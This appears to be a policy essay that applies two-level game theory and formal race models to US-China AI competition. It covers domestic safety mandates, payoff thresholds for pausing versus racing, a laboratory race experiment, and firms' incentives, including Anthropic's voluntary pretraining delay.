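# Two-level games in the AI race: states that compete abroad and regulate their own AI firms

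## States as both rivals abroad and regulators at home

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each government also writes the safety rules for its own AI firms. A rule that makes a firm test a model for longer, or hold it back, may prevent an accident, but it may also reduce the country's lead. Political scientists use two-level game theory to analyze governments in this position. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988), which introduced the theory, treats foreign bargaining and domestic politics as one linked game, in which the same leader takes part in both and what happens in each limits what the leader can do in the other.

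The US government acted in both roles in the autumn of 2026. On 13 September, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, President Donald Trump said that the United States led China and that "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", though he allowed that some guardrails were possible (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). On 3 December his administration's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledges are voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so they are not a safety mandate, meaning a binding domestic rule that makes AI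 firms test, slow, limit or disclose their development.

A press conference in Beijing on 31 July 2026 showed the Chinese state as both a rival abroad and a regulator at home. A spokesman for China's planning agency praised Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI for releasing models with around a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the agency promised to speed up work on a national AI Law, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

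### The Bonn summit and the two tables

Putnam started from the Bonn summit of 1978, which neither diplomacy nor domestic politics could explain alone. In the mid-1970s the Western economies were struggling to recover from the first oil shock. The Americans wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate demand and lift the other economies, while the Germans complained about American oil imports and the falling dollar. In the bargain they struck at Bonn, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of German national product, Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda pledged to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. The governments then did nearly everything they had promised.

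Putnam found that in each of the three capitals, a faction already wanted, for domestic reasons, the policy that foreigners were demanding, but had been losing the argument. Officials in Schmidt's own office favoured a stimulus but saw little hope of getting it past the finance ministry, the junior coalition party and the central bank. So Schmidt pretended to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil. Foreign pressure let these factions win, but on Putnam's account it would not have been enough in a country where no strong faction agreed with it.

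Putnam concedes that it is hard to prove what would have happened without the summit, and some of his evidence is guesswork by insiders. One Japanese finance official credited foreign pressure with 70 percent of the outcome, and a trade official credited it with half. The evidence from the American episode is stronger. Germany and Japan had enacted their side of the deal more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so he had a strong incentive to renege. He still went ahead in April 1979, and people on both sides of the fight inside his administration agreed that the Bonn promise had been instrumental.

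Putnam calls bargaining between governments Level I and the discussions within each country about whether to accept the result Level II. Ratification links the two levels. He uses the word for any domestic decision a deal needs to take effect, whether or not anyone votes. The US Senate ratifies a treaty by a two-thirds majority, but unions in an indebted country can also refuse ratification by withholding cooperation from an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. In 1930, Japan's military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. So a one-party state also has a Level II, even if its leaders have more freedom to ignore it.

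A government's win-set is the set of international (Level I) agreements that would pass a yes-or-no vote at home (Level II), where the text cannot be amended without reopening the talks. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. In an invented example, countries X and Y are negotiating a joint limit on a scale from 0 to 100. X can win domestic approval for any limit up to 60, and Y for any limit of 40 or more, so they can agree on anything from 40 to 60. If Y's legislature then demands a larger majority and Y's minimum rises to 55, the remaining range of 55 to 60 suits Y better. This is why negotiators like to say that domestic constraints prevent them from conceding more. If Y's minimum rises to 65, no deal is possible.

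Domestic groups compare a deal with having no deal, so a win-set grows as the consequences of no agreement get worse. It can also grow when a country is divided. In Putnam's example, 45 percent of constituents would accept deal A but not deal B, another 45 percent would accept B but not A, and 10 percent would accept either. Each deal then passes with 55 percent. If 90 percent would accept only A, deal B fails and the negotiator has fewer deals to choose from. Putnam limits this point to issues on which some people at home want what the other country wants. When everyone at home wants as much as possible and they disagree only over how hard to push, as he thought was true of the American-Soviet arms talks, division makes failure more likely. AI safety looks like a mixture of the two kinds of issue, because fear of the technology could put some Americans and some Chinese on the same side,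 but fear of the other country could not.

Even a deal that both leaders want can fail. A government may break a promise because it gains by doing so, which Putnam calls voluntary defection. It may also be unable to keep a promise because of domestic opposition, as when Congress declined to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to give up in the Kennedy Round of trade talks. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and the other government can find it hard to tell from cheating. Leaders can also block deals their countries would accept. By Putnam's reading, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with some reservations, but Woodrow Wilson would not.

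### From negotiated agreements to a race

Putnam built the theory for negotiations that end in an agreement. His cases are economic summits, peace treaties, the Panama Canal and IMF loans. In *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), other scholars applied the theory to arms deals among allies, East-West bargaining over Germany and the failed World Economic Conference of 1933. The United States and China have had few such agreements on AI to ratify. Shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" and that it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge a shared risk (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026).

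Without an international agreement to approve, ratification must mean that domestic groups accept a policy of restraint, such as a licensing rule or a pause of some months. No single vote decides this, because firms can lobby against the policy, legislators can override it, voters can punish the president who adopted it, and all of them can change their minds when the rival releases a strong model. Each government also chooses its own level of restraint, so the two countries no longer need to approve the same policy.

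The win-set also depends on what people at home expect the rival to do. A legislature that would accept a six-month delay if Beijing imposed the same delay might accept none if it thought Beijing was pressing ahead. This hardly arose in Putnam's cases, since a deal committed both sides at once. In a race, each country has, in effect, one win-set for a restrained rival and a smaller one for a racing rival. The difference in size gives a rough idea of how much fear of the rival, rather than dislike of regulation, is limiting the rules. Trump's stated objection, that regulation would help China, ought to weaken if China were visibly restrained, though it might not.

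Putnam used "reverberation" for foreign pressure that shifts opinion inside a country, as it did at Bonn. This part of his theory may apply poorly to the AI race, because the Bonn governments were allies and he expected pressure from an adversary to be more likely to cause a backlash. Something like that happened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that it would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

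The first player at the American domestic table is the president, who, like Putnam's negotiator, can veto any deal. Congress could write binding rules, but *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, September 2026) described it as divided and inactive. Regulators work alongside security officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed the December dates with the firms. Militaries could gain or lose capability from any limit, and Japan's experience in 1930 suggests that a government may need their consent. Frontier firms, which develop the most capable models, compete in the race, are subject to the rules and try to shape them. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their products in China and argue that the United States must protect its lead, but they also call for cooperation with China on safety. The public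 is uneasy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every area, until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But much of the anger that politicians meet is about data centres' demands on farmland, water and electricity, which a president could address without touching model safety. China has similar players, but its ministries and party leadership have far more influence than its voters.

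Firms in particular have reason to act in both the domestic and the international game. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests against other governments, while companies act strategically in that contest and sometimes try to capture the rules. A firm that dislikes a mandate can thus present a commercial objection as a concern about the national lead, and the government may struggle to tell the two apart.

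### Why rivals race, and why racing can cut safety

The most pessimistic account of the race models it as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose to race or hold back. If the rival holds back, racing wins the lead, and if the rival races, holding back means falling behind, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. This is the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone.

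Suppose each state's leaders believe that a rushed system may escape control and ruin the winner along with everyone else. Then each state does best if both hold back, and has reason to race only if it expects the other to. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and the players' expectations of each other decide which one they reach. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. For Roussel and colleagues, which game applies depends on how heavily a government weighs the harm from loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and cannot be stopped, against the prize for winning.

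The way to get rival states to cooperate depends on which game they are playing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) points out that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, so the stag hunt is the easier problem. Reassurance works in a stag hunt but does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because there a state that knows its rival will hold back still prefers to race. Domestic politics makes it harder to tell which game a state is playing, since its officials may rank the outcomes differently, and Putnam advised treating "the state" as a plural noun. For example, a president may see a prisoner's dilemma where a safety regulator sees a stag hunt.

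Neither game explains why a racer would be careless. Work on that question starts with *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that team. A team that lowers its safety is more likely to win, but its win is also more likely to end in disaster.

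If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1 (full precautions), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them and μ is the range over which capability varies. Suppose that μ is 1, so the largest possible gap in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping every precaution, and that e is 1, so each team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster. Two teams then choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the enmity between two teams is halved, they take full precautions. If it stays at 1 and both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

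These percentages follow from simple assumptions and are not a forecast, but they show how competition can make teams careless even when all of them fear the disaster. The model also leaves out any authority that could order a team to keep its precautions. A government has that authority over firms on its own soil, though it may choose not to use it. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study based on role-played AI races, contests between companies alone arose especially when states gave firms broad autonomy and ignored the risks. The legal article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a wider habit in which governments endorse responsible AI, but arms-race language leads them to defer or dilute actual constraints.

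When a government adopts a safety mandate, a rival government has to interpret it. The mandate may be a handicap that slows the country's own frontier firms and gives the rival a chance to catch up or pull ahead. It may be a bargaining chip that the government can adopt, keep or withdraw in exchange for a concession. Or it may be a costly signal, which reveals the government's intentions because a government with other intentions would find it too burdensome to imitate.

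## A race model with domestic politics added

When one country adopts a safety mandate, its rival can exploit the delay or match the rule, and the better choice depends on the game the two states are playing. Roussel and colleagues built a model in which a single payoff function produces the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and other situations, so it is easy to find the values that move two states from one game to another. They built it to challenge the view that a moratorium on superintelligence could never serve a state's own interest. The model treats each country as a single actor, but it is simple enough that a term for domestic politics can be added.

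### Two states that pause or race

Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each chooses once between pausing and racing. A state that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, meaning that if it wins, its system works with probability 85 percent and otherwise escapes control. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, which removes this risk but slows the state down. If both states pause, one of them still wins eventually, so pausing resembles a strict safety mandate more than a permanent ban.

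Four more numbers describe the situation. The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead of the follower in computing power, research and wealth. The uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and in practice it sets how much luck the race involves. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely receives 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. The last number, C, is the harm from loss of control, which both states suffer whoever caused it. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. A disaster in this model can be many times worse than the victory of a fully hated rival, whereas in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman it could be no worse.

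If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with logistic probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance, and a leader whose gap equals σ has a 73 percent chance. Racing while the rival pauses has the same effect as 0.15 of extra capability. With σ at 0.1, that multiplies the racer's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and raises its chance in an even contest from 50 to 82 percent.

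A state's expected payoff is then:

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance of losing) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. The winner's safety level alone decides whether a disaster happens.

Take two equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The payoffs to either state are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
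| **Race** | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

Pausing is a state's better choice once C reaches about 1.59 if its rival pauses, but only once C reaches about 8.86 if its rival races. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma below 1.59 and in the trust game between the two values. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does.

The middle range is so wide because pausing alone achieves little. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if both states race and 12.3 percent if only one does. A state that pauses while its rival races therefore lowers the chance of disaster by less than three percentage points, and its own chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 percent. If its rival is also pausing, its pause lowers the chance of disaster from 12.3 percent to zero.

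In the general case, let P be a state's own chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ, with s at the racing level. Against a pausing rival, a state does at least as well by pausing as by racing when C is at least W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1. Against a racing rival, the same is true when C is at least sW(1 − P)(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1. Two intermediate lines in the printed derivation contain misprints, but the final thresholds that Roussel and colleagues give follow from the payoff function.

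### Four worlds

When one state leads, the two states have different values of P, so there are four thresholds, two for each state. Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption both states race. The Trust world is the trust game. In Subversion the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony both pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas put the boundaries at these values of C:

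| Leader's gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

A small lead makes mutual restraint harder to start, because the follower has more to gain by racing. But it lowers the cost, C, above which both states are sure to pause. A leader ahead by 0.1 will pause whatever the follower does once C passes 4.31, and a follower who knows this prefers to pause too.

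Subversion appears only when the lead is nearly as large as the speed gained by racing, which in this model means a gap above about 0.13. With a gap of 0.2, a pausing leader still beats a racing follower 62 percent of the time. The leader can therefore be careful, but the follower sees that caution as a chance to overtake. Two governments that agree entirely about the danger can thus behave differently because one is behind.

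Less rivalry and more luck both favour restraint. If equal rivals have W = 0.7 instead of 1, so that the loser keeps some of the benefit, the two thresholds fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then has less effect on who wins.

### Adding a domestic term

Roussel and colleagues say their model leaves out "nested games." American parties, for example, compete for the presidency every four years, and the ruling party may choose a policy that helps it keep office over one that is better for the country in the long run.

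The term comes from Tsebelis's *Nested Games and Rationality* (1990), which studies political choices that look mistaken until the observer notices a second game. One example is the Finnish presidential election of 1956, which an electoral college decided in two rounds. The Socialist candidate could not beat Urho Kekkonen, but the conservative could, so the Socialists could have kept Kekkonen out by withdrawing their candidate in the conservative's favour. They kept their candidate in, and Kekkonen won by 151 votes to 149. Tsebelis explains that the Socialist leaders would have had to justify a withdrawal to their own activists and voters, which made it the wrong move once both games counted. He places national leaders in the same position, since they play both an international game and a domestic one. He studies the main game but lets events in the other one change its payoffs.

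The same method works for the race. The following extension is an illustration and is not part of the published model. Let d be the net domestic benefit to a government of imposing a safety mandate, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. It is positive if the mandate brings the government more support than trouble at home and negative if it brings more trouble, whatever mixture of voters, firms and officials produces it. A pausing government adds d to its payoff, and a racing government adds nothing. For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and the same d in both countries, the thresholds for C become:

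| Domestic benefit d | Pausing pays against a pausing rival | Pausing pays against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.40 | 12.52 |
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| +0.1 | 0.77 | 5.21 |

When C is 2 and there are no domestic politics, the states are in a trust game, since a government facing a pausing rival gets 0.50 from pausing and 0.45 from racing. If the mandate lowers each government's payoff at home by 0.1, pausing yields only 0.40, and both race whatever the other does. They are back in a prisoner's dilemma, although neither has changed its view of the danger or the other country. A domestic benefit can have the opposite effect. When C is 6, the states are in a trust game if d is zero, but if d is +0.1, each would pause even if the other raced.

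The second threshold moves by about 3.65, compared with about 0.82 for the first. A state facing a racing rival can reduce the danger only a little by pausing alone, so a large change in C is needed to offset a small domestic loss.

If the mandate is popular in one country (d = +0.1) and unpopular in the other (d = −0.1), mutual pausing is stable only when C is at least 2.40, the threshold for the reluctant country. Mutual racing stops being stable once C passes 5.21, the threshold for the willing country. Domestic opposition in either country can therefore rule out mutual restraint when the danger seems moderate, but support in one country is enough to end the race when the danger seems great, because the other then has reason to follow.

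Domestic support for a mandate may also depend on the rival's behavior, as a win-set does. If a government gains 0.1 from a mandate when the rival is restrained but loses 0.1 when the rival is racing, the thresholds become 0.77 and 12.52. Nearly every plausible value of C then produces a trust game. Domestic support of this kind makes a mutual pause harder to reach but easier to maintain once reached.

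We can only guess how large d might be. If superintelligence is worth as much as its promoters think, no bill or election matters nearly as much as a tenth of its value. But only the government's own payoff counts here, and a president who expects to face voters before superintelligence arrives may give the election more weight. Near a threshold, a very small d is enough to change the government's choice. At C = 1.5, for example, racing against a pausing rival beats pausing by only 0.011.

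### How much depends on the assumptions

Perhaps the model's least realistic feature is that each state chooses only once. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied one-shot and repeated versions of a similar race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The prize in their model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Two equal countries each develop it at a baseline or accelerated pace, and acceleration by either causes harm to both. The one-shot version is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds that harm. Otherwise, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

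In the repeated version, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and until it does, both countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress. Suppose that a country accelerating alone gains 0.3 and loses 0.2, for a net gain of 0.1 in a single round. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round and each country keeps to one strategy, the baseline pace becomes stable when its interim return exceeds the accelerated one by about 0.011 a round. These interim returns are the nearest thing in the published models to d. The example suggests that a modest benefit collected every year can outweigh a large prize that may be far off, and that restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer.

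Repetition also lets each country threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, provided it can detect the breach. But Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the United States and China in a game whose single-round equilibrium is mutual sabotage, and found that repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes both made the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appeared only after Root added risks that accumulate over time.

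The model lets states only pause or race, with nothing in between, and this restriction matters more than it first seems. Roussel and colleagues defend it as the way governments decide, and say that Trust and Subversion emerge partly because of it. If one of the equal rivals, with C at 2, cuts its safety level only slightly, to 0.95, while the other pauses, the cheater gets 0.53, which is more than the 0.50 from keeping to the pause. If both states can choose any safety level between 0 and 1, the trust game disappears. In the only equilibrium, both choose a level of (1 + C)/5, up to a maximum of 1. At C = 2 that level is 0.6, which means a 40 percent chance of disaster, and both take full precautions only once C reaches 4.

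This model has the trust game's two equilibria because small cuts are impossible. That assumption fits a rule with a clear limit, such as a ban on training above a certain size, if each side would notice a breach, but it fits poorly when a regulator can relax testing requirements a little each year. Roussel and colleagues expect that a third option, more safety without a halt, would be rational in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone". *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the racers as firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, these firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

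Roussel and colleagues' 15 percent figure is a judgement based on forecasts and surveys, none of which compares racing with pausing. They cite median forecasts of about 5 percent for human extinction, and surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale. Respondents to an older survey put the risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 percent. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to try other values.

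If the risk from racing is 5 percent and racing still gives the same boost in speed, pausing alongside a pausing rival is worthwhile only when C is at least 6.77, instead of 1.59. In the published model, however, the same number sets both risk and speed, so lowering the risk also lowers the speed, and the threshold rises only to 2.93. The threshold also depends on the assumption that a paused project carries no risk. If pausing carried a 5 percent risk and racing 15 percent, the threshold would be about 2.0.

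The answer also depends on what a pause means. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simpler game where nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause, and both get zero. Building against a pausing rival is then the better choice unless the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is here the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a 10 percent chance of doom. At a 15 percent chance, doom must be at least 5.7 times as bad for this to happen, compared with 1.59 times in the model of Roussel and colleagues. The ratios differ because states that pause in their model still expect to share in the prize. A mandate that delays superintelligence should therefore be easier to sustain than one that forbids it.

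A more basic objection is that fear of disaster may not restrain anybody. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled the last stage of a race, when each side must decide whether to deploy AGI first. The first to deploy pays its own investment cost and takes most of the prize. If the system is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with human ones, both sides suffer the same loss. A state would suffer that loss whether it moved first or second, so the loss cancels out when the state compares the two options. Suppose the investment cost is 1, the system is safe with probability 0.85, the loss from misalignment is 10 and the second mover gets nothing. A state then prefers to deploy first once the prize exceeds 1.18, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 2.94. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", and it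 widens as the loss from misalignment grows.

This result depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, it expects its rival to deploy with the same risk, so waiting makes nobody safer. Tan accepts that Abraham and colleagues may be right about the period before the race begins, but says the cancellation applies once the race is under way. Tan's model corresponds to the extreme case of the earlier thresholds, in which a state faces a rival that is certain to race.

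Tan also finds that a state has more reason to deploy first if it thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's, and that this reason grows stronger the worse it thinks a disaster would be. In the example, if the rival's system were safe with probability 0.80, the prize needed to justify deploying first would fall from 1.18 to 0.59. Officials who fear loss of control and distrust the other country's engineers might therefore be the most eager to race.

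A domestic penalty, by contrast, does not cancel, because it falls only on the government that deploys. If deploying first carried an extra domestic penalty of 0.5, the prize needed to trigger deployment in Tan's example would rise from 1.18 to 1.76. Tan reaches a similar conclusion about private liability, which raises the cost of unsafe deployment for the developer responsible.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they think the perceived cost of loss of control is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, which 28 countries signed that November, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This is evidence of growing concern, but C is a ratio, so it may have stayed the same or fallen if governments have also come to expect more from superintelligence.

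### What people do in a laboratory race

All these models assume that states calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do when they play one. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players saw each other's previous choice, earnings and progress, then simultaneously chose "safe" or "unsafe" development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit for the round if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

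The player who had advanced further by the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they were not. From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent and 55.8 percent at 60 percent, even though a winner who always chose it at the higher level would keep the money only one time in ten. The researchers had also registered a prediction that people's taste for risk in a separate gambling task would predict their choices, and it did not. They added the 10 percent group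 later. Its players chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups, but the difference was small and not significant in the main regressions.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after seeing these results. The clearest pattern is that players imitated their opponents, as people would in a trust game. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model.

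The evidence on falling behind is weaker. In the fullest statistical model, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice, but only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, it was not significant (p = 0.113). In a simpler model without interactions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. Position and behaviour are hard to separate, partly because unsafe choices put a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these associations as causal.

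The experiment also differs from a race between states in three relevant ways. The risk fell only on the winner, so the players lacked the shared reason for restraint that C represents. Two unsafe players also earned more per round than two safe ones. And since no player answered to voters or a legislature, the results can't be used to estimate d.

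## How a common domestic rule changes the race among home firms

The race models above treat each country as a single actor that picks its own safety level. In practice, a government decides whether and how to regulate several firms that are racing one another. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest frontier labs said publicly that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. If the leaders are right, part of the race is domestic, and a government could end that part without any foreign agreement. It would need a common rule, meaning one limit that binds every frontier firm in the country equally.

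### Why firms race faster than they would together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference such a rule could make. It models a "takeoff", the period in which AI speeds up its own development. In the model, this period starts when an AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research (fixed at 5 percent) and capability research, which produces stronger models. The lab chooses the share for capability research and keeps it fixed throughout the takeoff.

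The danger of a catastrophe rises with a model's capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab has done more safety research by the time it reaches each stage, but it also spends longer there. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen the exposure to danger, so neither the racing labs nor a common rule would slow development.

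Gan identifies two forces that make competing labs go faster than they would if they decided together. One is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, but with three labs, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The other is the contest for a commercial prize. A lab that arrives a year ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by 2.5. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this, since one of the labs will win the prize in any case.

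The model measures danger as a cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers H by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 0.083. The contest supplies 0.075 of this. A common rule moves all the labs together, so it is worth extending by a month whenever that lowers H by just 0.0025.

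| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

With only one of these forces, the labs would move far more slowly than they do in the race, because each force multiplies the effect of the other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger will accept three times as much danger for the same chance at the prize.

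A research share of 0.06 percent nearly bans capability research at the start. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by month 69 that share provides more than three times the research computing that a racing lab has on its first day. For the same reason, modest limits have little effect. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

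The calibration is illustrative. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three firms from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and adjusted the contest until the model reproduced that figure. The contest's large role is therefore partly a result of the calibration. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the contest explains less than half of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. If that probability is below about 12 percent, no contest reproduces the assumed speed, because the labs' impatience and the hazard externality alone would make them go faster. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though these are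 for risk in general and not for a takeoff at full speed.

The rule also maximizes only the labs' joint value, so it leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

### A firm that slows down alone

If one of the three labs voluntarily adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent in Gan's calculation, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction the same limit achieves when it binds all three. If the lab instead cuts its share to 10 percent, the probability falls only to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if a rule held all three labs to that share.

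The restrained lab removes only its own third of the danger. Under the same equations, the probability would be about 61 percent if its rivals did not slow down at all, so their slowing lowers it by only about four points. The restrained lab finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, which cuts its chance of the prize from one in three to roughly one in a hundred. A pledge by all three labs would not hold either, since each would gain by secretly speeding up.

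Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about leading by example. In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026). In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small change depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab is worth without it, and otherwise they speed up. In both models, a firm has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that also binds its competitors removes the penalty for caution.

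Anthropic has tried unilateral restraint on a small scale. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

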